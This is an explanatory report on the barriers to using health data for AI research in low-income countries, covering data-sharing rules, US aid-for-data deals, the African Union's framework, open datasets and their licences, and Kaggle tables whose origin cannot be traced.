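Researchers may not use data even when data are available, though funders and journals often assume they will. *Data reuse in global health*, by Waithira and colleagues, cites a review of three clinical trial data repositories in which researchers had requested only 15.7% of more than 3,000 datasets. In the paper's own survey, respondents in poorer countries more often had trouble understanding the data they received.

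Some obstacles arise inside the hospital before anyone applies for records. Kaushik and colleagues reviewed 22 publications on sharing health data in low- and middle-income countries, then interviewed 15 people in Thailand, an upper-middle-income country, to see whether the barriers reported in them also existed there. They sorted the barriers into seven kinds.

| Kind of barrier | In the publications | In the Thai interviews |
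|---|---|---|
| Technical | Power cuts, poor internet, handwritten records | Different data formats, even within one organisation |
| Motivational | Staff and managers see little value in good data | Too little staff time, few rewards for sharing |
| Economic | Small clinics cannot afford equipment | Public hospitals cannot afford security tools |
| Political, legal and policy | Missing guidelines, poor compliance with existing rules | Numerous and unclear laws, fear of breaking them |
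| Ethical | No explicit consent, worries about confidentiality | Frequent breaches of hospital systems |
| Social | Patients don't know their rights | Little public knowledge of data law |
| Organisational and managerial | Staff shortages, unclear responsibilities | Hospitals treat data as a profitable asset |

The Thai interviews suggest that a privacy law can discourage even the sharing it permits. One policy maker said that when Thailand's Personal Data Protection Act took effect, people "stopped sharing data altogether" because they had misunderstood it. Hospitals feared that no law would protect them if they released a record wrongly, so refusing was the safe choice. CIPESA counts at least 44 African countries with data protection laws, and many hospital directors there presumably face the same choice without a lawyer.

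The review is less useful for understanding AI research in low-income countries. Kaushik and colleagues included only publications connected to systems for exchanging health information, so many of the barriers concern sending records between clinics rather than giving researchers access to them. Only two of the listed publications have AI as their main subject, and the search ended in October 2022, the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Five of the 22 publications are about Kenya, and only one is about a single country on the World Bank's low-income list for the year to June 2026, Sierra Leone. Of the 50 people contacted for interviews in Thailand, 35 did not take part, and the 15 who did were experts and officials rather than patients.

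King and colleagues report a first-hand account from one interview about Uganda, a low-income country. The informant said that getting data took a long time and frustrated developers, especially because they had to involve so many people. Some of those people doubted that AI was useful and didn't want developers to have the data. The informant also said that clerks might use phone numbers to identify patients and might not know how to encrypt a file. Deleting names does little to protect patients if the records still contain their phone numbers. This account is one person's view and gives no dates or durations.

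### Writing the rules in Zanzibar

Zanzibar's health ministry has tried to replace its case-by-case decisions with a clear procedure. Tanzania is a lower-middle-income country, but many of the ministry's difficulties are likely to arise in poorer countries too. In 2022 a consultant wrote the ministry's first policy on protecting and sharing data, but nobody put it into practice. D-tree, a non-governmental organisation that had worked with the ministry for about ten years, then brought the responsible units together. A committee decided to start with rules on who may see data and with better security.

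D-tree drafted guidelines that included a request form, a standard data use agreement and instructions for de-identification. Four units of the ministry discussed the draft first, then the disease programmes, the main referral hospital, the national statistics office and legal advisers. A working group endorsed it, a translator put it into Swahili, and the ministry's leaders approved it. Meanwhile, a consultant wrote security guidelines and trained staff who would then train their colleagues. All of this setup took about 18 months, which does not include the time an applicant waits for an answer.

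In March 2024 the ministry was distributing the access guidelines, but D-tree had not yet trained staff to use them. Li and colleagues could therefore report only the improvements they expected. They work for D-tree, the ministry and a British university, so they were describing their own project. Ministry staff still decide on outside requests, with no committee that includes people from the communities the data describe. The ministry cannot afford more advanced arrangements, such as secure environments for outside researchers, and it struggles to hire people with the necessary skills, who can earn much more elsewhere.

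Researchers who get approval may find the data incomplete or inaccurate. Some clinics have no working blood pressure monitor, and health workers record little because they are short of time. Staff may also misreport an avoidable death if they expect to be punished for it. More records of this kind don't solve the problem, because a model trained on them will learn the same mistakes. Li and colleagues conclude that better rules and technology alone can't make the data good enough for AI, because the quality of the data depends on the health system that produces them.

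### The case for refusing

An official may be right to refuse a request for records. Neighbours may recognise a district hospital's patients even in a file without names. Records from an HIV clinic may also reveal a patient's sexual orientation, and same-sex relations are a crime in Uganda.

Patients have little legal protection if their data is leaked or misused. CIPESA describes enforcement of African data laws as uneven and coordination between health ministries and data regulators as often weak. A Ugandan patient whose record leaks from a laptop in another country has little chance of compensation, and the ministry has no practical way to get the copies back. Even UK Biobank, which has far more money and lawyers, could not prevent someone from offering its participants' data for sale.

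Officials also have reason to doubt that their country will benefit. Foreign teams have often collected data in poor countries, published the results under their own names and left, which critics call extractive or "parachute" research. In Zanzibar, the vast majority of outside requests come from abroad, and Li and colleagues write that many studies produce academic papers but no direct benefit to the health system. The ministry has therefore asked some universities to sign a second agreement that obliges them to help train its staff in research.

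Waithira and colleagues found a similar imbalance in their survey. Data users in high-income and upper-middle-income countries reported more personal benefits, such as career advancement, than users in poorer countries, although the difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.046). Users in the richer countries also produced more publications. Respondents rated the importance of guidance on authorship and credit at 4.0 out of 5, compared with 3.6 each for financial and legal help.

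Countries can also end up paying for products developed from what they shared. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to the World Health Organization (WHO), after an Australian company had used an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine that Indonesia feared it could not afford.

These are good reasons to control what data leaves a country, but much weaker reasons to turn away a Ugandan student who wants to analyse de-identified records inside a Ugandan hospital. Yet slow and unclear procedures probably hurt the student more than a foreign team, which can pay a local coordinator to visit the ministry every week.

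Patients may also be more willing to share their data than officials assume. D-tree surveyed 97 people enrolled in a community health programme in Zanzibar. Only 1% were concerned about health workers and government staff seeing their data. For de-identified data, 4% were concerned about access by university researchers in the country and 5% about access by those abroad. However, 44% didn't know who could see their data, and 32% didn't know why it was collected. Some may also have hesitated to criticise a programme that provides their care. These answers can't replace informed consent, but they don't support refusing every request on patients' behalf.

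People also disagree about who owns a record. One interviewee told Kaushik and colleagues that Thai hospitals act as owners, although the information legally belongs to the patient. African governments increasingly claim control for the state in the name of data sovereignty. A ministry can use this argument to protect its citizens from a foreign company, or to hand over their records without asking them.

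### American health aid in exchange for data

The argument over sovereignty became more heated in December 2025, when the United States began signing health agreements that tied aid to data. It had closed its aid agency, USAID, earlier that year, and in January 2026 it left the WHO, which had given it information about outbreaks. African Business' *US aid-for-data deals meet African resistance* (2026) reported in July that the United States had signed agreements worth about $20.6 billion with more than 30 countries, 21 of them in Africa, including two low-income countries, Uganda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In return for five years of funding, governments promised to provide patient data and pathogen samples for up to 25 years.

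African Business presents the deals partly as an attempt to get training data for American AI companies. Their stated purpose was to detect and fight infectious disease, and under its agreement Kenya would avoid providing data on individuals "to the maximum extent practical". Totals alone, such as the number of malaria cases in each county, would have been of little use for training a diagnostic model. But the wording allowed exceptions, and the two governments had not yet listed the data systems or the people who could use them.

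Ghana, South Africa, Zambia and Zimbabwe rejected the deals or paused talks. HealthTimes' *Africa CDC defends health data sovereignty as African states push back* (2026) reports that Zimbabwe would have sent biological specimens to American laboratories and gained access to the results and to technologies developed there. But Nick Mangwana, a senior official in Zimbabwe's information ministry, said the country had no guarantee of access to any resulting vaccines or treatments. He also objected that the United States was not offering its own epidemiological data in return.

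Alberto Lemma, a researcher at the London think tank ODI Global, told African Business that African countries that withhold data are no worse off than before. He wants them to bargain together and ask for AI tools, lower prices and local research partnerships in exchange for their data. This is sensible advice for dealing with large foreign companies, but a government that turns down a deal tied to aid may lose money for HIV treatment.

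Kenya, a lower-middle-income country, signed its health funding deal with the United States on December 4, 2025. The United States committed $1.6 billion and Kenya $850 million. The Consumer Federation of Kenya and Senator Okiya Omtatah challenged the deal in court. According to Xinhua's *Kenyan court nullifies U.S. health funding deal* (2026), the federation argued that Kenyan courts and regulators would be unable to recall the data or oversee how foreigners used them.

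The High Court suspended the deal that same month. The Court of Appeal lifted the suspension in May 2026 and gave its reasons in October, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). The judges feared that interrupting treatment for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria would lead to deaths, and the government said that 1.4 million Kenyans depended on the programmes. The court did not decide whether the deal was constitutional.

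On December 8, 2026, Justice Patricia Nyaundi of Kenya's High Court declared both the health deal and the related data-sharing agreement void with immediate effect. The court refused the government's request for a 30-day suspension to allow for consultations, as ABC News' *A Kenyan court nullifies a $2.5bn 'America First' health deal* (2026) reports.

According to *High Court of Kenya Declares the Kenya* (2026), a summary by the Kenyan health rights group KELIN, the court objected to how the government made the agreements. The government had not met the constitution's requirements for public participation, transparency and accountability. On this account, the court did not forbid Kenya to share health data with another country, and a government that consulted the public properly might be able to sign a similar agreement.

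The case was about an agreement between governments and didn't involve academic researchers, but it may still affect them. Kenyan officials must now consider the court defeat when they decide whether to approve a foreign university's request. If they react as Thai hospitals did to Thailand's new privacy law, some will refuse requests that the ruling doesn't cover.

### The African Union's framework

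In October 2026 African Union member states validated the African Continental Health Data Governance Framework, a set of common principles for health data. According to a statement by the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC), the union's public health agency, the framework provides common safeguards against misuse of data and guidance for countries writing their own laws (*AU Member States Validate African Continental Health Data Governance Framework*, allAfrica, 2026). It also proposes a "federated" approach, in which countries exchange information across borders but each keeps control of its own systems. CIPESA adds that the framework includes principles on active consent and supports FHIR, a technical standard that helps different record systems exchange data.

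The framework has not been adopted yet. Africa CDC still has to include the amendments countries agreed on and take the text through the African Union's policy process, and it expects the Union to consider the text in 2027. CIPESA wrote in June 2026 that the framework had been endorsed in February, which is hard to reconcile with the steps Africa CDC says remain. After adoption, each country has to put the framework into practice, which could take years. The African Union's convention on cyber security and personal data dates from 2014 but came into force only in 2023, and CIPESA says its impact is still limited because countries have been slow to ratify it.

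Africa CDC's statement contains no rule on how researchers would apply for records. Common rules should help researchers who work in several countries, but a student who needs records from one hospital would gain little from them. *Africa Has The Science. Now It Needs To Govern Its Health Data* (2026), an opinion article, argues that differences between national rules make cross-border research harder, and a team that wants to combine records from Uganda, Rwanda and Malawi currently has to satisfy three sets of laws.

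The framework could make that student's work harder. If countries legally require active consent with no exception for existing records, ethics committees could no longer waive consent, and most studies of past patients would become impossible. Hospitals may also have less freedom to decide for themselves, since Jean Kaseya, the head of Africa CDC, says the framework "puts governments in the lead".

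The most likely result is tighter control over data that leave a country, with little change for some years for people who request data within their own country. Ministries could help those applicants much sooner by publishing the name of the office that handles requests, the documents it needs and a deadline for its reply.

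## Health datasets that can be used without credentials

A student in Kampala waiting for permission to use Ugandan records can download 21,799 heart recordings from Germany the same afternoon, without giving a name, a referee or a training certificate. Other open datasets contain X-rays, photographs of skin lesions, hospital admissions and national health surveys. Some cover hundreds of thousands of patients, but across all these datasets, almost none of the patients live in a low-income country.

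| Dataset | Country and years | People | Labels | Demographic fields | Licence or terms | How to get it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PTB-XL | Germany, 1989–1996 | 18,869 (21,799 ECGs) | 71 kinds of ECG finding | Age, sex, height, weight | CC BY 4.0 | Download from PhysioNet (1.7 GB) |
| CODE-15% | Brazil, 2010–2016 | 233,770 (345,779 ECGs) | Six abnormalities, death | Age, sex | CC BY 4.0 | Download from Zenodo (46.3 GB) |
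| MIMIC-III demo | United States, 2001–2012 | 100 | Diagnoses, treatments, death | Age, sex, ethnicity, insurance | ODbL | Download from PhysioNet (103 MB) |
| MIMIC-IV demo | United States, 2011–2016 | 100 | Diagnoses, treatments, death | Age, sex, race, insurance | ODbL | Download from PhysioNet (15 MB) |
| eICU demo | United States, 2014–2015 | Over 2,500 intensive care stays | Diagnoses, severity, death | Age, sex, ethnicity | ODbL | Download from PhysioNet (131 MB) |
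| ChestX-ray14 | United States, 1992–2015 | 30,805 (112,120 X-rays) | 14 chest findings | Age, sex | No restrictions, credit required | Download from NIH's Box folder |
| Shenzhen X-rays | China, 2012 | 662 | Tuberculosis or normal | Age, sex | Credit requested | Download from the US National Library of Medicine |
| Montgomery X-rays | United States, published 2014 | 138 | Tuberculosis or normal | Age, sex | Credit requested | Download from the US National Library of Medicine |
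| PAD-UFES-20 | Brazil, 2018–2019 | 1,373 (2,298 photographs) | Six kinds of skin lesion | Age, sex, skin type | CC BY 4.0 | Download from Mendeley Data |
| DATASUS | Brazil, since the 1990s | Millions of admissions, births and deaths a year | Diagnoses, causes of death | Age, sex, race, municipality | Public government data | Download by state and period from the health ministry |
| NHANES | United States, since 1999 | About 5,000 a year | Examinations, blood tests, questionnaires | Age, sex, ethnicity, income | Public domain | Download by table from the US health statistics agency |
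| Maternal Health Risk | Bangladesh, years not stated | 1,014 records | Low, medium or high risk | Age | CC BY 4.0 | Download from the UCI repository |
| Pima diabetes table | United States, published 1988 | 768 women | Diabetes or not | Age | Marked as public domain | Sign in to Kaggle and download |

CC BY 4.0 is a standard licence that lets anyone copy, change and sell the material as long as they credit its makers. The Open Database License (ODbL) is similar, but anyone who publishes an adapted version of the database must release it under the same licence.

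### Heart recordings

PTB-XL is one of the most widely used open collections of ECGs, and PhysioNet counts about 2,000 publications that cite it. Wagner, Strodthoff and colleagues (2022) explain in *PTB-XL, a large publicly available electrocardiography dataset* that Germany's national measurement institute acquired the recordings from Schiller, which makes ECG machines. Up to two cardiologists labelled each recording, although some of the original reports came from the machine's software.

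Wagner and colleagues divided the recordings into ten groups. They recommend training a model on the first eight, tuning it on the ninth and testing it on the tenth. All of a patient's recordings are in the same group, so a model can't get a good score by recognising a patient from its training data. A student in Malawi who follows this division can compare a result directly with one from Stanford that used the same division.

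The documentation matters because the data are easy to misread. To comply with American privacy rules, the file lists patients over 89 as about 300 years old, so a model trained on the uncorrected age column will learn from false ages. The first version, released by Wagner, Strodthoff and colleagues (2020) in *PTB-XL, a large publicly available electrocardiography dataset*, had 21,837 recordings, 38 of which turned out to be duplicates. The file also has no field for race or ethnicity, and the recordings are about thirty years old.

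CODE-15% is more recent and far larger than PTB-XL. Paixão, Meira and colleagues (2021) drew it from a public telehealth network that helps local clinics in 811 of the 853 municipalities in the Brazilian state of Minas Gerais, so it covers people in small towns as well as those who reach a teaching hospital. It labels only six abnormalities, but unlike PTB-XL, it records whether and when each patient died during follow-up. Researchers can therefore use it to study whether an ECG predicts survival.

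The size of such files is also a barrier. On a connection of 2 megabits per second, PTB-XL takes about two hours to download and CODE-15% takes more than two days. If mobile data costs $2 a gigabyte, downloading CODE-15% costs about $93, roughly a month's income per person in a country at the upper limit of the low-income group. However, CODE-15% comes in 18 parts, and one part of 2.7 gigabytes holds around 20,000 ECGs, enough for a thesis. PTB-XL includes a second copy of every recording at a fifth of the sampling rate. Judging by their format, these copies should take up only about half a gigabyte in total.

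### Hospital records

The open hospital records are samples from databases that require credentials. *MIMIC-IV Clinical Database Demo* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) contains records of 100 patients treated between 2011 and 2016, selected in order of their random ID numbers. The sample has the same tables as the full database but no doctors' notes.

With only 100 patients, the dataset is too small for testing a model. Suppose 10 of them died in hospital and a model correctly flagged 8 of those 10. Its sensitivity, the share of deaths it identifies, would be 80%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from 44% to 97%, so the model might miss more than half of deaths or almost none.

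The older MIMIC-III sample, *MIMIC-III Clinical Database Demo* (Johnson, Pollard and Mark, 2019), contains 100 patients chosen at random from those who later died. Every patient therefore has a date of death, though some died long after leaving hospital. A student who calculates a death rate from this sample, or trains a model to predict who eventually dies, will get a meaningless result.

Both samples are still useful for teaching and preparation. A lecturer can give the MIMIC-IV sample to a class without each student having to apply to PhysioNet. Researchers waiting for PhysioNet's approval can write and test a program on the sample, then run it on the full database once they have access. PhysioNet's new software package can also show the first rows of a table without downloading the rest, which helps people decide whether the data are worth applying for.

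*eICU Collaborative Research Database Demo* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2021) is large enough for a simple model, with more than 2,500 stays from 20 of the larger American hospitals in the full database. Johnson and colleagues warn that some intensive care units had no electronic connection for certain kinds of data, such as laboratory results. A blood test missing from the data may therefore still have been done and used in the patient's care.

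None of these samples can replace the full databases. Open data are weakest for the kind of research that made MIMIC famous, which needs detailed records of thousands of hospital stays, including doctors' notes.

### X-rays and skin photographs

Images are much easier to find. ChestX-ray14, from NIH's research hospital, has more than 112,000 chest X-rays. NIH's software extracted the labels from radiologists' written reports, and an estimated 10% of the labels are wrong. Google Cloud offers better labels for 4,374 of the images. Three radiologists reviewed each of these images until they agreed, or took a majority vote if they couldn't. Users must fill in a form to get these labels.

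The X-rays are free to download from NIH's own folder, but Google charges users to download its copy of the same images.

The two best-known open X-ray sets for tuberculosis are much smaller. They come from a hospital in Shenzhen and the public health programme of Montgomery County, near Washington, and together have 800 images, 394 of which show signs of tuberculosis. The National Library of Medicine also provides clinical readings and hand-drawn outlines of the lungs for the Montgomery set. Tuberculosis is a leading cause of death in many low-income countries, yet these images come from a rich American suburb and one of China's wealthiest cities. Few of the patients are likely to have had untreated HIV, which changes how tuberculosis looks on an X-ray.

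A collection of chest X-rays from a mass screening programme in Ho Chi Minh City is closer to the conditions in which poorer countries use X-ray-reading software. It is available on the Dryad repository and accompanies *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs*, a test of two versions of a commercial program. The World Bank classed Vietnam as a lower-middle-income country for the year to June 2026.

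PAD-UFES-20 contains skin photographs that staff at a Brazilian university programme took with smartphones. Most open skin datasets consist of images taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying lens that few rural clinics own, so this one better matches the images a health worker could take. However, the programme mainly treats descendants of European immigrants in the state of Espírito Santo, and a model trained on these photographs may work poorly on darker skin.

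### National records and surveys

Brazil's health ministry publishes records of individual hospital admissions, births and deaths through its data department, DATASUS. The records omit names but include age, sex, race and municipality. The files are in Portuguese and in an unusual compressed format. The public admission files have no number that identifies a patient across visits, so someone admitted three times appears as three people. This rules out most studies of readmission.

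DATASUS has still supported a lot of research. *A scoping review of the landscape of health-related open datasets in Latin America* (Restrepo, Quion and colleagues, 2023) found that 54 of 141 papers using open data from the region relied on it. Researchers have also built more convenient datasets from Brazil's public records, including one that covers more than 1.3 billion doses of childhood vaccines from 1996 to 2021.

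The American counterpart is the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), whose staff examine about 5,000 people a year in mobile clinics and test their blood. The survey includes extra people from some groups, such as older adults, so users need to apply the published weights to get figures for the whole country. Its convenience has also led to a surge of formulaic papers.

### Datasets that are open only after registration

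The most important survey data from low-income countries come from the Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS), and they are free but not fully open. Since 1984 the DHS have interviewed households in more than 90 countries, including Malawi, Uganda and Rwanda, about births, child deaths, vaccination and illness. Many surveys also tested blood for anaemia, malaria or HIV. Users must register, describe their project and wait for approval, although researchers often call the data open. Users must also make a separate request for map coordinates and HIV results. The programme shifts the coordinates of each surveyed community by up to several kilometres so that nobody can find the households.

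The United States paid for most of this work through USAID and ended the funding in February 2025. Staff then stopped handling new data requests. The Gates Foundation later provided interim funding, but it is safer for a student to get approval for a specific survey before choosing a thesis topic that depends on it. UNICEF's household surveys, the most obvious substitute, also require registration.

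The loss of American funding also affects datasets that others derive from the surveys. *Towards equitable AI for women's health* (Schor, Caolo and colleagues, 2026) lists LivWell, an open collection of statistics on women's living conditions in 52 countries, drawn mostly from DHS. Anyone can download it, but it contains regional averages, so a researcher can use it to find places where few women give birth in a clinic, but not to train a model that predicts an individual woman's risk.

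An owner can release part of a dataset openly and control access to the rest, as with Brazil's CODE collection of ECGs. The open part, CODE-15%, covers 15% of the patients. According to the page for the full *CODE dataset*, researchers who want the rest must belong to an educational or research institution, explain their purpose and have an agreement signed. Abreu and colleagues' *CODE II dataset* (2026) has 2.7 million newer ECGs, also available only on request. Independent researchers can't get the restricted ECGs from either collection, but they can develop a method on CODE-15% and ask someone with access to test it on the rest.

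### Small tables

The UCI repository, run by the University of California, Irvine, and Kaggle, a website for data science competitions, have hundreds of small health tables. They fit on any laptop and download in seconds even on a poor connection. The Pima table has eight measurements for each of 768 women of the Pima, a Native American people in Arizona. *Glucose-ML* (Prioleau, Lu and Cui, 2025) notes that machine learning researchers have used it since 2007.

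Such tables are good for learning to program, but they are too small and old to be good evidence about patients today. Many uploads on Kaggle also don't state where the data came from.

### FairHealth, a library built on open data

*FairHealth* (Yesmin, 2026) presents a free software library that uses only data available without an institutional agreement. Yesmin, an independent researcher in Boston, wanted others without the support of a hospital or university to be able to repeat the work. The library has tools for checking whether a model treats groups of patients differently, explaining its predictions, and training it across hospitals without moving their records. It also downloads six datasets automatically.

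| Dataset | Contents | Size given by Yesmin | Country and income group |
|---|---|---|---|
| PTB-XL | ECGs | 21,837 records | Germany, high |
| UCI Drug Reviews | Online reviews of medicines | 215,063 reviews | Not stated |
| Maternal Health Risk | Measurements in pregnancy | 1,014 records | Bangladesh, lower-middle |
| Bangladesh Dengue | Dengue cases and tests | 4,700 records | Bangladesh, lower-middle |
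| Bangladesh PDNA 2022 | Flood damage | 87 subdistricts | Bangladesh, lower-middle |
| MIMIC-III demo | Hospital records | 100 patients | United States, high |

Three of the six datasets come from Bangladesh, and none comes from a low-income country. Yesmin spells out "LMIC" as "low-income country", which overstates the coverage of the poorest countries. The figure for PTB-XL is the old count, which includes duplicates. Yesmin also says the MIMIC-III sample requires a free account, but anyone can download it from PhysioNet without one.

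Only two of the three Bangladeshi datasets describe patients, and they have 5,714 records between them. The third comes from the government's assessment of the 2022 floods, and Yesmin uses it to rank places for aid. It contains no health outcomes for individuals.

The library's dengue tool shows how the available columns limit a model. It takes a person's age, sex, district, type of area and type of house, but no symptoms. Yesmin had to leave out "leaky" columns, which give away the answer. In the published example, the tool classifies an eight-year-old boy in urban Dhaka as a severe case and recommends immediate medical attention, with no data on whether he has a fever. Its accuracy was 79%, but a nurse would learn little from a warning based on where a child lives.

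FairHealth shows that one person without an institution can build and share a working set of tools on open data. It includes PTB-XL, which Yesmin uses to test methods for making ECG models fairer. Its Bangladeshi data are a much less convincing basis for tools that clinics in Bangladesh could use.

### Who is missing

People benefit less from medical AI if too little data represent them. Alberto, Alberto and colleagues (2023) call this "data poverty" in *The impact of commercial health datasets on medical research and health-care algorithms*, and point out that open datasets often come from just one or a few institutions. Three reviews of different kinds of data suggest which people are missing.

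The widest gap is in medical images. Reinke, Christodoulou and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Imaging AI Competitions Lack Fairness*, examined 249 competitions held between 2018 and 2023, in which teams try to build the best model on the same images. Researchers keep using these images for years afterwards. The competitions set 458 tasks, of which 70% used data from the United States, 16% from China and 13% from Germany. Only 1.0%, or about five tasks, used African data. Africa had about a tenth of the tasks expected from its population, and North America had almost sixteen times the number expected from its own.

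The competitions' heavy use of MRI, the most common image type at 35% of tasks, makes this worse. Compared with how often American doctors use MRI, CT and ultrasound, the competitions used MRI 4.4 times as much and ultrasound only about a sixth as much. Many hospitals in low-income countries have an ultrasound machine but no MRI scanner, so a competition that asked for brain MRIs could be of little use to hospitals in Malawi even if it recruited them.

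Competition organisers also left out much of what users need to know about the patients. Only 30% of tasks reported how many patients were male and female, and 5% gave the age distribution in enough detail. Without this information, nobody can tell whether a model works equally well for women and men. Reinke and colleagues studied only competitions, though, so their count excludes African datasets that no competition used. Two-thirds of the competitions took place at a single conference series.

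Restrepo and colleagues' review is more encouraging about Latin America. They found 61 datasets covering 23 countries and territories, and 85% of the papers had at least one author at an institution in the region. Local researchers evidently use open data when it exists. One of the datasets has 1,229 skin images for diagnosing leprosy, which researchers in places like Boston or Berlin would have little reason to collect.

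But the number of datasets overstates how much clinical data is available, because the 61 include Google Maps, Twitter's data service and several counts of COVID-19 cases by country. Only 23 of the 141 papers created their own dataset, and the rest used data that others, mostly governments and international organisations, had already published. Brazil appears in 59% of the papers and Suriname in 9%. No country in the region is on the World Bank's list of low-income countries for the year to June 2026. The review supports the idea that one well-run government service can supply a whole research community, but Brazil has far more money for such a service than Chad.

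Data on women's health are scarce almost everywhere. Schor and colleagues list 87 sources that researchers can download or request, at least 45 of them open. The open ones include national statistics from the World Bank and the World Health Organization, which nobody can use to train a diagnostic model. All 12 biobanks on the list require an application.

Apart from global collections, only one of the 87 sources includes African data. It is a study of depression after childbirth in South Africa, an upper-middle-income country. Four sources come from the World Health Organization's South-East Asia region. Schor and colleagues name three open datasets of gynaecological images, all ultrasound scans, but their table lists one as available only on request. They found many more sources on cancer than on menstruation or common gynaecological conditions. Companies that make period-tracking apps have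 menstrual cycle data but don't make it openly available.

The catalogue puts the Pima table under Europe, although the Pima live in Arizona. Researchers who want to know whom a dataset represents should check its original documentation rather than rely on a list, even a recent one by specialists.

### Why a file without a valid licence may be unusable

Being able to download a file doesn't give a researcher the right to use it. Copyright law reserves all rights by default, so when the owner doesn't state a licence, users can do only what their country's law allows everyone to do. Reinke and colleagues found no licence for 16% of the 398 competition tasks whose terms they analysed in detail.

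How much a missing licence matters depends on the use. Copyright in many countries doesn't protect single facts, such as a blood pressure reading, but it may protect the way someone selected and arranged them, and European law has a separate right for databases. A student who analyses an unlicensed table for a thesis will probably never hear from the owner, but may be unable to publish a corrected copy of the table, which a journal might demand. A start-up takes a greater risk, because an investor or a buyer will ask whether it had the right to train its product on the data.

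Prioleau and colleagues collected ten public datasets for diabetes research, covering 2,559 people who wore glucose sensors. Five of the datasets require an agreement. The other five are open but cover only 193 people, and three of them, two from Shanghai and one from Chile, had no licence when the collection appeared. Without those three, the open data covers 61 people, about 2% of the total, all in the United States.

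A licence can also cause problems by what it forbids or by contradicting another statement from the owner. Reinke and colleagues found these faults among the tasks they analysed:

| Fault | Share of tasks | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Different sources state different licences | 20% | Users may follow the wrong one |
| The licence forbids "derivatives" | 18% | It is unclear whether a trained model is one |
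| An open licence, but users must register | 13% | The data are less open than they appear |
| A licence, but the data are gone | 8% | Nobody can repeat the research |

80% of the tasks had at least one inconsistency, but this figure overstates the legal problem because it includes datasets that have a restrictive licence and require registration, which is often lawful. Reinke and colleagues found potentially unlawful terms in 38% of the tasks, based on public information without a legal review of each case.

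Combining datasets creates further conflicts. Suppose a team merges the MIMIC-IV sample, which is under the ODbL, with a table whose licence bans commercial use and requires any adapted version to carry the same ban. If the team publishes the merged database, it must do so under the ODbL, which allows commercial use. The team can't obey both licences, so it may have to keep the merged database private. Data under CC BY 4.0, such as PTB-XL and CODE-15%, are much easier to combine.

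Licensing terms can be hard to find even for a famous dataset. *ChestX-ray8 (also referred to as ChestX-ray14)* (2026), a catalogue entry from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), notes that the article describing the X-rays gives none. According to Google's page, there are no restrictions beyond giving credit. A careful user keeps a dated copy of such a statement with the data, since web pages change and the people who could answer questions change jobs.

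A licence is also worthless if the person who granted it didn't own the data. The UCI repository withdrew the Pima table years ago because of permission restrictions, but copies remain on Kaggle, labelled as public domain. Anyone who uploads a dataset can select that label, even if they only copied the file.

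## Public datasets whose origin cannot be verified

Researchers at least know who the women in the Pima table were and where they lived. For some other health tables on Kaggle, nobody has been able to confirm that the patients exist. Researchers have still published more than a hundred models trained on two of these tables, and a few may have influenced patient care.

### Why a good test score cannot replace a known source

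A dataset's provenance is the record of who collected it, from whom, where, when and how. Even a simple table is hard to interpret without that record. If a column named "stroke" contains only ones and zeros, a one might mean that a brain scan showed a stroke last week, or that a patient remembered having one ten years ago. The timing of the other measurements matters too. A stroke often raises blood glucose for a few days, so if nurses took the blood samples afterwards, a model would learn to treat an effect of the stroke as a warning sign.

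Researchers usually test a model by training it on about 80% of the rows and measuring its accuracy on the rest. Both parts come from the same file, so the test shows only that a pattern in one part also appears in the other. If a student invents 5,000 patients with a short program that gives older people and smokers a higher chance of a stroke, a model trained on 80% of them will learn the program's formula and do well on the remaining 20%. Splitting the rows differently or using a better algorithm won't reveal that the patients are invented, because the same formula produced every row.

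Images of real patients can mislead a model in a similar way. IEEE Spectrum described a review of AI studies that used medical images to detect COVID-19. Of the 62 studies that passed basic quality checks, 16 had used images of children's lungs as the healthy examples and images of adults' lungs as the COVID-19 cases, without mentioning the children in their methods. A model could score well by telling children from adults. Readers could have spotted this at once if they had known which images came from children.

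Duplicate rows also inflate a model's test score. *Multiclass Diabetes Dataset* removed 174 duplicates from a public table of 1,000 people. If each duplicate matched one other row, 348 rows were in pairs. With a random fifth of the rows held back for testing, about 28% of the test rows would have a copy in the training data. A model that memorised its training data and was right about 70% of new patients would then score 78% (0.28 + 0.72 × 0.70).

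### The stroke and diabetes tables

Alexander Gibson, a doctoral student at the Queensland University of Technology in Australia, was looking for data to build prediction models when he came across Kaggle and began to wonder where its datasets came from. In *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance*, Gibson, White and colleagues (2026) examined two of them, one on stroke and one on diabetes. They chose these two because they were large, public and widely used in peer-reviewed studies but lacked a clear source, so the results can't be used to estimate how common such datasets are on Kaggle. Adrian Barnett, Gibson's supervisor, plans to audit 100 Kaggle datasets to find out whether the problem is enormous or the team was "just unlucky".

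The team assessed the tables with nine items from TRIPOD+AI, a guideline on what researchers should report when they develop or test a clinical prediction model. Collins, Moons and colleagues, in *TRIPOD+AI statement*, updated a 2015 version to cover machine learning. (Gary Collins, the first author, also worked on the Kaggle study.) According to Code & Cure's *If You Cannot Trace The Data, Do Not Trust The Model*, a podcast episode about the study, the items include:

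- the source of the data
- the dates and setting of collection
- any processing or quality checks
- the outcome that the model predicts
- the handling of missing values

QUT (2026) reports that both tables scored 0 out of 9. The items are not hard to satisfy. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence for Sepsis Prediction in Emergency Departments*, a review of 36 studies, found that nearly all reported their sources, dates, settings, eligibility rules and outcome definitions.

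The stroke table has 5,110 rows, with columns such as age, marital status, type of work, glucose and smoking. The uploader's description, reproduced on the web page *Stroke Data*, ends by giving the origin as "Confidential Source" and stating that the data are only for educational purposes.

The numbers themselves are also odd. Some of the oddities could have an innocent explanation.

| What the team found | Why it is suspicious | Possible innocent explanation |
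|---|---|---|
| Thousands of repeated patient records | Two people rarely share every measurement | The columns are few and coarse, so some people match by chance |
| Very few missing values | Clinics often fail to weigh or test someone | Someone deleted the incomplete records |
| Only 18 different values for glucose, and 18 for HbA1c, in 100,000 rows | Both measurements vary almost continuously | Someone grouped the values |
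| A weak link between glucose and HbA1c | HbA1c reflects average glucose over about three months | One glucose reading depends partly on the last meal |

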